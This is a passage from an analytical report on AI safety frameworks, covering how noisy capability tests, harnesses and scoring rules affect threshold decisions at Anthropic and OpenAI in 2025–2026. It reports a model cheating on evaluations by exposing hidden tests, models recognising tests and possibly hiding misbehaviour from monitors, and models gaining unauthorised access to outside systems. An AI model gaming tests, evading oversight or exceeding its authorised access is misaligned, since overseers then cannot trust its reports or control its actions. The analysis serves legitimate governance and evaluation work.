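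All these reviews assess documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its document suggests. It might apply a vague word like "meaningful" very strictly, or ignore a precise threshold when a release is due. SaferAI gave its top mark to Anthropic a few months before Anthropic replaced the policy that had earned it. Reports on particular models give more direct evidence of what companies do. The contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) include a separate assessment against the tracked level for weapons, so Google was using that new tier within six months of writing it.

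The frameworks don't cover some of what companies do. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, far less than the 60 to 90 days its chief executive recommended. The thresholds in the July policy had not included a waiting period.

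## Experiments on whether AI indicators can carry a threshold

Test results from 2026 show that no current test can reliably place a model above or below a threshold when the model's ability is close to it. This partly supports developers who defend vague thresholds by arguing that the science of testing is too young for numbers. But testers can estimate much of the error, and a regulator can set a trigger that allows for it.

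*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies two standard measurement criteria, reliability and validity, to company safety levels. A test is reliable if repeated measurements agree, and valid if it reflects what people care about. Running a test more often improves only its reliability.

### Three attempts out of ten, then six

The 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast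 is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Suppose a rule required stronger safeguards once a model could complete the attack at least half the time. The first version, with three successes in ten attempts, would seem to be under the threshold, and the second, with six in ten, over it. But with so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 7 to 65 percent for the first version and from 26 to 88 percent for the second, so both intervals include 50 percent. If the nine successes were divided at random between the two sets of ten attempts, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37 percent of the time.

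With so few attempts, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must show with this much confidence that its model's success rate is below 50 percent, the model may succeed at most once in ten attempts. If the regulator must show that the rate is above 50 percent, it needs at least nine successes. With two to eight successes, neither could prove its case, so a rule that specified only "50 percent" would leave out the most important choice, which is who must prove it.

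About 100 attempts would narrow the interval to roughly ten percentage points either way, and nearly 200 would be needed to reliably distinguish a 60 percent success rate from 50 percent. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so 200 attempts could use 20 billion tokens.

Those attempts would still only measure how well the model attacks this particular network, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems when given access, but says it doesn't know whether the model can attack well-defended ones.

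Other results are more informative than the count of completed attacks. The first version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, and this average includes progress made in attempts that nearly succeeded. The newer version completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first version had never done. The newer version was probably more capable, but the scores of three and six alone could not have established that.

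### What to do with a cheat

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model's interim submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

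| How METR could count the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. If a regulator had set a limit of, say, 40 hours, whether the model exceeded it would have depended on the scoring rule.

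Counting a cheat as a failure is fair to a developer whose model lacks the skill, because cheating doesn't show that the model could have solved the task honestly. But it may also miss a skill that the model has but didn't need to use. Counting a cheat as a success overstates the model's programming ability, although breaking into the test system is itself a skill that a cyber threshold should capture. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

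METR's usual scoring rule gives the lowest estimate, so a model that cheats more can appear less capable. For an action threshold, the regulator should fix the scoring rule before the test and have the tester publish the results under the other rules too. METR believes the instructions and wording of tasks affect how often models cheat, so a tester could reword the tasks and run them again.

### One model, two scores on the same day

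A test result also depends on the harness, the software that presents the test to a model and controls what the model remembers between turns. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules themselves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

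The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, which OpenAI prefers, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long histories. This difference in memory affected scores more than the reasoning setting did. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7 percent on OpenAI's harness, far above its best result on the standard one. On the standard harness, it scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little (35.2 against 17.5 percent), which is hard to explain if the score is a steady measure of ability.

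OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, when two changes to the memory settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize replies that a plain harness lets it compare companies' models under the same conditions, and it now publishes both results. Readers can still confuse the two. Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that TNW had made the same comparison.

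Testers who measure skill at cyberattacks face the same choice of harness as those who use puzzle games. An attacker will use whatever harness works best, so a test that triggers safeguards should also use the best one available. OpenAI had a strong reason to look for a better harness because a high score on a prestigious benchmark is good publicity. A developer has much less reason to look for one when a high score would bring new duties.

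A regulator that always used the best available set-up could not compare results over time. AISI caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens for this reason, and acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. The obvious solution is to use a fixed set-up to follow the trend and the strongest available one to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Running both costs more, and somebody has to keep looking for the strongest set-up.

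### Novices in a laboratory

Several company thresholds for biological weapons concern how much a model helps people with little training, so the most direct test is to put novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants attempted laboratory tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training, but nobody taught them the methods.

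The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) did so. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

This result makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled a novice's chance of completing the core tasks, but it doesn't rule out that they doubled or halved it. A trial this small would probably miss the 1.5-fold increase used as the capability threshold in the earlier hypothetical derivation.

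Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. The tasks turned out to be harder than experts and a pilot had suggested, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, they would have needed about 320 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

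Measures of partial progress were more favourable to the models. In 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the group with models got through. The researchers later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, which estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped a little, but the range also includes no gain and a loss.

Tests done on a computer had very different results from the laboratory trial. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The two studies don't contradict each other, because their tasks and measures differ. But if a threshold were set at a twofold gain for novices, models would exceed it in the computer study, while the laboratory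 trial would not show whether they did.

It was tempting to blame the gap on manual skill, which no chatbot can supply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, weaken that explanation. Their November 2026 reanalysis, by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, looked at how participants with models had fared in assembling DNA. The original study had recorded 56 of them as requesting the right materials, and only 12 went on to succeed. But many had requested several DNA fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so up to 41 percent of those who could have succeeded did so. (People who chose correctly may also have been more skilful, so the others might have done worse at the bench.)

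Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made. The trial is therefore poor evidence about current models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so a regulator can't yet tell how different the result would be.

Even a precise trial would measure laboratory skill, not the number of outbreaks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a stronger result, a fivefold gain in a future trial, with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A regulator needs this kind of conversion to turn a tolerated risk into a capability threshold. The forecasters' estimates moved closer together after they saw the completed trial's results and one another's answers, but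 the estimates may still be inaccurate.

### Models that recognise a test

All these measurements rely on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts in companies, government, nonprofits and universities, warns that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. The experts disagreed about the value of "honeypots", staged situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. If the model recognises that the situation is staged, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do in a real one.

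METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents and OpenAI had reported them. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

METR's reasoning is sound, but it makes the number of incidents a bad basis for a threshold. A fall from 20 incidents to 2 might mean that the model has improved or that the monitoring has stopped working. One remedy is to plant known examples of misbehaviour in the records and count how many the monitors find. If they find 95 of 100, a low count of real incidents is more believable, although a model may still hide misbehaviour in ways the planted examples don't cover. METR says that an ordinary pre-release test can't settle the matter, and that outsiders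 would need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

A model that recognises a test for a dangerous skill may hold back, but it can't demonstrate a skill it doesn't have. So once testers have ruled out cheating, a score above the threshold is stronger evidence than a score below it. A developer that wants to rely on a low score should also have to show that it tried hard to draw out the skill, and let outsiders check the model's written reasoning and internal activity for signs of holding back. AISI expects both kinds of evidence to become less dependable if models stop reasoning in text that people can read.

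### How far below the danger to set the trigger

Kasirzadeh argues for a larger safety buffer, so that a model moves to a stricter level while its estimated risk is below the usual threshold. The earlier example of a 21-step trigger used invented figures for test error and growth, but published estimates of both exist for time horizons.

Suppose analysts believe that a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours. AISI calculates from METR's data that the horizon for software tasks has been doubling about every 4.2 months. If testers examine models every four months, a model with a 20-hour horizon could be followed, before the next test, by one with a horizon of about 40 hours. The developer therefore has to act when a model's horizon reaches 20 hours.

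The test may also be wrong. METR put the horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The true value could therefore be about 2.16 times higher or lower than the estimate. Allowing for that error as well gives

40 ÷ 2 ÷ 2.16 ≈ 9.3 hours

The trigger is less than a quarter of the danger level. The table compares it with higher triggers, assuming that the measured horizon is as likely to be double the true horizon as half of it. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours needs action, but one at 10 hours doesn't yet, because it should reach only 20 hours before the next test.

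| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm for a 10-hour model | Chance of missing a 20-hour model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (no margin) | Under 0.1% | 96% |
| 20 hours (growth only) | 4% | 50% |
| 14 hours (part of the error) | 20% | 18% |
| 9.3 hours (growth and error) | 57% | 3% |

With no margin, the regulator would almost always act too late. With the full margin, it would almost never miss a model that needs action, but it would needlessly stop most 10-hour models. A 57 percent false alarm rate is a nuisance if the trigger only requires a second test, but if it delays a release by months, developers will reasonably object and the regulator may come under pressure to ignore the alarm.

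The full margin would also have made the dispute over scoring rules less important. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours, all above 9.3, so any of them would have set off the trigger. The choice of rule would have mattered only for deciding what to do next.

The growth estimate is less reliable than it looks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and then two new models substantially exceeded both trends. If the horizon quadrupled between tests instead of doubling, the trigger would have to fall to 4.6 hours. METR has instead used judgement to account for growth. When it assessed GPT-5, it considered both the model it had tested and whether further incremental development of similar models was likely to be dangerous.

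### Better tests instead of wider margins

Reducing the error is more attractive than widening the margin. If testers could halve the error, so that the true value was within a factor of about 1.47 of the estimate, the trigger could rise to 13.6 hours. The chance of missing a 20-hour model would stay the same, but the chance of a false alarm for a 10-hour model would fall from 57 to about 6 percent. Where the error comes from having too few tasks, halving it takes about four times as many tasks. This would be a lot of work, because AISI has only six cyber tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and few human timings for those.

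Adding a second test can also reduce false alarms without increasing the chance of a miss. Suppose a regulator sets the trigger at 14 hours on two tests with independent errors and acts if either result reaches it. The chance of missing a 20-hour model is then about 3 percent, the same as with a single test and a 9.3-hour trigger. The chance of a false alarm for a 10-hour model is a little over a third, compared with 57 percent for the single test. The advantage shrinks if both tests share a flaw, such as a weak harness or a model that recognises them both.

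When its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol proved unreliable, METR relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. This was sensible, but OpenAI was supplying evidence about its own model, and it also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR warns readers not to treat the report as robust formal oversight.

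Quick, cheap benchmarks can give early warning between expensive trials. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running. He proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do, and using the benchmarks to test each new model in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for more than a year. He thinks skilled staff are harder to find than the money.

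This schedule assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a later trial turns out badly, so it won't work for a model whose weights are already public. The co-author also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, since recent biological filters probably took months to develop. A cheap early-warning test could prompt developers to start that work.

Intermediate steps can serve as early warnings too. In the laboratory trial, final successes were too rare to support firm conclusions, while progress through the steps was easier to compare. But progress may not lead to success. The group with models did at least as well at every earlier step of assembling DNA, but no better at finishing it.

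Tests also become saturated when models get too good at them. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks every time, even under the token cap, so those tasks can no longer measure the limit of its ability. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, so a threshold of 9.3 hours would be within the tasks' range, but one of 40 hours would not. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed an early trigger, but it can't rule out a more dangerous ability.

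AISI is building harder simulations with active defenders because it expects that undefended networks will stop showing differences between the best models. Scores from a new test can't be compared directly with scores from the old one, so a regulator would need to run both on the same models for a while. It should also start building the replacement before scores reach the ceiling, perhaps when a model first completes most of the hardest tasks, because the work takes time. A law that named a particular test could be out of date within months, so it would be safer for the law to name the ability and let the regulator publicly update the test, its harness and its scoring rule.

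## Threshold decisions on actual models, 2025 and 2026

When Anthropic and OpenAI classified their models in 2025 and 2026, uncertain test results explained only some of the disputes over which tier a model belonged in. The companies and their critics also disagreed about who had to prove what, what a tier required of the developer, and what the tiers were for. More testing can resolve disagreements about a model's capabilities, but not about the meaning of a safety framework's wording. It therefore helps to sort the disputes by subject: the objective, the indicator, the position of the threshold, the burden of proof, the response, or the choice of who decides.

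### When nobody can rule it out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards that it had never used for a released model. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether Opus 4 met this threshold.

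The most direct evidence came from a planning trial that Anthropic describes in Claude Opus 4's system card, the technical report released with the model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The internet-only group scored 25 percent on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Other tests gave mixed results.

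| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the internet group's score; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% counts against danger, above 80% counts for it | 83% and 72% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, but so was the previous model |

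In the planning trial, Opus 4 stayed within the range that Anthropic considered acceptable. But each average had a margin of 13 points, and if the internet group had scored 22 percent instead of 25, the ratio would have been 2.9. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, had a ratio of only 1.7, and Anthropic kept the older safeguards for it.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, pointed out that the upper threshold, at five times a 25 percent baseline, was 125 percent. If scores stop at 100 percent, no model could have reached it, and the trial could have cleared a model or left it in doubt but never shown that it was dangerous. Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether scores stopped there, because Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores. They still thought the company was largely justified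 in adding the safeguards, because the danger remained plausible after the tests.

People can dispute the evidence and still accept the decision because Anthropic had set the burden of proof beforehand. Anthropic explained that its policy at the time applied the stricter safeguards both to a model that had reached the threshold and to one not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, defended this approach in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying that Anthropic wanted to "bias towards caution" where it couldn't rule out the risk. The company kept the option of removing the safeguards if later tests showed that the model didn't need them.

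OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs for its users. A model met the threshold for High biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) concedes that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this. Seven outside experts found that the agent answered questions about as well as a specialist, but that its mistakes could set a fairly experienced person back by months. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5.

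OpenAI's main reason was that small improvements add up. If each of five releases raises a novice's chance of success by 10 percent, the chance grows by 61 percent overall, but a developer that compares each model only with the previous one sees five minor changes.

*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the classification as a good example for other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post about the release, objected that OpenAI's security standard for High models, which the classification triggered, was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

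For GPT-5, OpenAI repeated the wording about definitive evidence. This is cautious, but it means the company never has to specify what would count as definitive evidence. The safeguards stay on, which is fine as long as they impose little burden.

### From doubt to Critical

Precaution is much more disruptive at OpenAI's Critical level, where the framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, several safety experts argued that the models involved had already reached that level. The Critical level covers a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, as well as one that carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Nathan Calvin of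 the advocacy group Encode AI thought the breach looked "awfully like" a match.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed but saw a possible defense for OpenAI. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the breach may not have included the most severe. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish the results.

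In August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and in September it put the model there. Between those dates, the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). If OpenAI had committed in advance to treating doubt as sufficient at the Critical level, as it had done in practice for biology, nobody would have needed to argue in July about what "all severity levels" meant. OpenAI would only have had to ask whether it could show that its models were below the threshold.

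The burden of proof also affects how testers score refusals. A model that refuses a dangerous task may be unable to do it or only unwilling. According to Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as successes. Suppose a hypothetical model completes 30 of 100 attack tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. It scores 30 percent if refusals count as failures, 50 percent if testers exclude them, and 70 percent under OpenAI's rule. Martino Lena considers the rule defensible but objects that the system card does not distinguish it from a technical choice, although adopting it means preferring one kind of error over another.

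### What a High rating required

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, as its first High model for cyber capability, though it again had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its framework required for such a model. These safeguards were supposed to stop the model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, so skipping the safeguards could have been illegal.

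OpenAI denied breaking the law. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law with latest model release* that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had set out this reading in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy, based on the company's tests and the judgement of its internal experts.

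Calvin replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI had already predicted, when it released the earlier programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that its models would soon cross the High cyber threshold.

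OpenAI's reading makes some sense if the safeguards exist to stop a model from carrying out attacks by itself, since a model that can't work alone for long needs them less. But OpenAI applied opposite burdens of proof within one decision. It treated the model as High for cyber capability because it couldn't show otherwise, but as lacking autonomy because its tests hadn't shown any. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitutes. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cyber capability, the safeguards would have applied even under its own reading.

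Johnston returned to the subject in July, because the models in the Hugging Face breach had reportedly run independently for days. This suggests that models became autonomous quickly, but not that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the legal question remained open. One rule would prevent most such disputes. A developer could clarify its framework at any time, but the new reading would apply only to later models, and the stricter reading would hold until then.

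### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's 2026 thresholds distinguish models that can help make existing chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) from models that can help make novel ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

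Those two statements are consistent, but the threshold may be in the wrong place. In an invented example, one model raises the chance that each of ten well-funded groups succeeds with a known weapon from 20 to 30 percent, which adds one expected attack. Another raises a single team's chance of making a new weapon from 1 to 3 percent, which adds 0.02 expected attacks. Only the second model has moved towards CB-2, although the new weapon would have to kill 50 times as many people for the expected harm to be equal.

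Anthropic could answer that a new weapon might well be that much worse, since nobody would have a vaccine or a test for it. That is a fair reason for a separate threshold. But somebody would have to estimate how much worse it would be, and with an agreed limit on expected deaths, they would at least know what to compare.

The protection that Mythos 5 received also raises a question. Anthropic designed ASL-3 security in 2025 to stop attackers other than governments from stealing a model's files, and a thief could run the model without its filters. Well-resourced attackers are therefore the people whom an unprotected Mythos 5 would help most and the people best able to get one. If they include governments, ASL-3 security may not be enough, even if the model is below CB-2. (Anthropic may have strengthened its security since 2025.)

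Anthropic also used Mythos 5 as a reference point when it released Claude Opus 5 in July. It judged that the new model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5 and gave it ASL-3 protections. That is reasonable if the assessment of Mythos 5 was right, but any mistake in it carries over to Opus 5. In its 2025 system card, Anthropic had warned of a "frog-boiling effect", where gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold.

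### Twice as fast, or a quarter of the work

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In July 2026 the company judged that Opus 5 had not crossed this threshold and was not close to replacing its research staff. In September it published an index by which Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. It isn't obvious how a model could lead a quarter of the research without coming close to the threshold.

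With Claude leading 26 percent of the work, progress could be well under the doubling threshold or just over it. If Claude did its share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, a year's work would take 0.74 of a year, and progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also made people one and a half times as fast at the rest, the same work would take 0.49 of a year, and progress would be about twice as fast. Anthropic would have to measure how much Claude speeds up the other 74 percent to know whether the threshold has been crossed.

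The index is still useful as a warning, because a share that goes from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is likely to keep rising. An earlier trigger tied to the index, say at 10 percent, could have started an outside review several months before Anthropic decided in November that it had met the threshold. Because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, the reviewers would need to check a sample of the ratings.

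Anthropic has also had to abandon indicators. In one 2025 test, a model had to write a program that finds near-duplicate lines in a file. A success rate of 20 percent or more meant the test could no longer rule out the ability to do programming tasks that take people 2 to 8 hours. Opus 4 succeeded 33 percent of the time and Sonnet 4 28 percent. Anthropic then declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out that ability.

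Dropping the test was probably right. On a harder set of 42 programming problems, Opus 4 solved fewer than 17 on average, and the threshold was solving more than 21. But a company that retires a test after its own model crosses the threshold will look as if it is avoiding the consequences, even if its reasons are good. It would look better if the company named the replacement test before any model crossed the original threshold.

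### A model that oversteps

In summer 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Capability tiers were only partly aimed at this kind of failure. They mostly concern what a model could do if it tried or was asked to. Overstepping is a tendency, and it can get worse from one version to the next while the model's skills stay the same. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against a model that works against its developer, but a capability rating triggers them, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also wrote capability into its objective, which is to prepare for "capabilities that create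 new risks of severe harm". If the objective had named just the harm, OpenAI would have asked sooner what else can cause it.

Capability still matters because it limits how much damage a model can do. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach and that the economic damage was minimal. He fears that more capable agents with the same tendencies could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. On that view, a developer needs one threshold for what a model can do and another for how often it misbehaves. The second should get stricter as the model becomes more capable.

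*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases of unauthorised access, and later a fourth, or roughly one in 40,000. At that rate, a developer whose agents ran a million similar tasks a day would see about 25 cases a day. The true rate could be far lower, since most ordinary work gives a model less opportunity than a cyber test does, or higher if the search missed cases. A developer could still publish such a rate for every model, and outsiders could debate what the limit should be.

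OpenAI acted on GPT-6.1 Astra without a published limit of this kind. Its caution may have been right, but nobody outside the company knows how much overstepping it considered too much, or whether the next model would have to do better. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI also found that it could monitor Astra's reasoning less reliably than before, and released the model anyway while promising to accept no further decline. That promise works as a threshold only if OpenAI measures the reliability of its monitoring the same way next time.

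### Who makes the decision

In each of these cases the developer classified its own model. The developer knows the model best, but it also has the most to gain from a lenient result, and it chooses which outsiders may examine the model. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, however, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access. Both decisions may have been made in good faith, but outsiders had no say in them.

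Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses unknown to the company. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. The evaluators could not query the model involved or directly view the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

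One person found previously unknown weaknesses in three weeks, which suggests that access is valuable, but the OpenAI visit shows how much the developer can still limit it. Charnock and colleagues therefore want continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and access to any information the evaluators request unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. The developer could remove sensitive details from a report but not unwelcome findings. Serious concerns would go to the company's board, and eventually to a government body if nobody resolved them.

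But close access can weaken independence. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to share the staff's views, and some may hope for a job there. Charnock and colleagues suggest contractual cooling-off periods, mainly to protect the company's secrets, but these would also reduce the problem of evaluators hoping to be hired.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company,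 but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

With these levels, readers would know how far to trust an audit that places a model below a threshold. In an AAL-1 audit of GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, auditors might have confirmed that OpenAI ran its autonomy tests. Auditors with deeper access could have asked whether internal users had seen the model work alone for longer. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company they inspect. They would let an audit's findings lapse when the conditions behind them change, which for AI could be within days.

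Neither arrangement gives outsiders the power to refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything, and they would count a power to stop as real only once someone had used or tested it. The European Commission has come closest to having this power since August 2026, when it became able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But developers still write most of the definitions it enforces, as Martino Lena notes. An embedded evaluator with excellent access would likewise depend on the developer's definition of "all severity levels".

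For now, developers assessing their own models have the most access and the least independence, while outside testers using an ordinary interface have the most independence and the least access. Embedding evaluators at the developer is the most promising compromise for finding out what a model does. Deciding what a threshold means requires much less access, so a regulator could do it without placing staff at the developer.

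### What an agreed objective would have settled

Several of these disputes concern more than one thing, so any count of them is rough.

| Decision | Mainly in dispute | Would an agreed objective have settled it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 | Burden of proof | No; the tests left the model's danger unclear |
| ChatGPT agent rated High | Burden of proof | No, for the same reason |
| Astra and the Critical level | Burden of proof | No; the evidence and the wording were both unclear |
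| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | Response | Partly; it would show why autonomy matters, but not whether the model had it |
| Mythos 5 below CB-2 | Position of the threshold | Largely; known and new weapons could share one measure of harm |
| Pace of Anthropic's AI research | Indicator | No; the company needed a better measurement |
| Models that overstep, including GPT-6.1 Astra | Objective | Largely; it would have called for a limit on overstepping |
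| Mythos 5.1 withheld from AISI | Who decides | No |

An agreed objective would have largely settled two of the eight decisions, helped with one and left five open. Fixing the burden of proof in advance might have helped more. Anthropic had such a rule for Opus 4, and even people who doubted the evidence could accept the result. OpenAI had no equally clear rule for autonomy or for the Critical level, and critics accused it of breaking its own framework in one case and overlooking it in the other.

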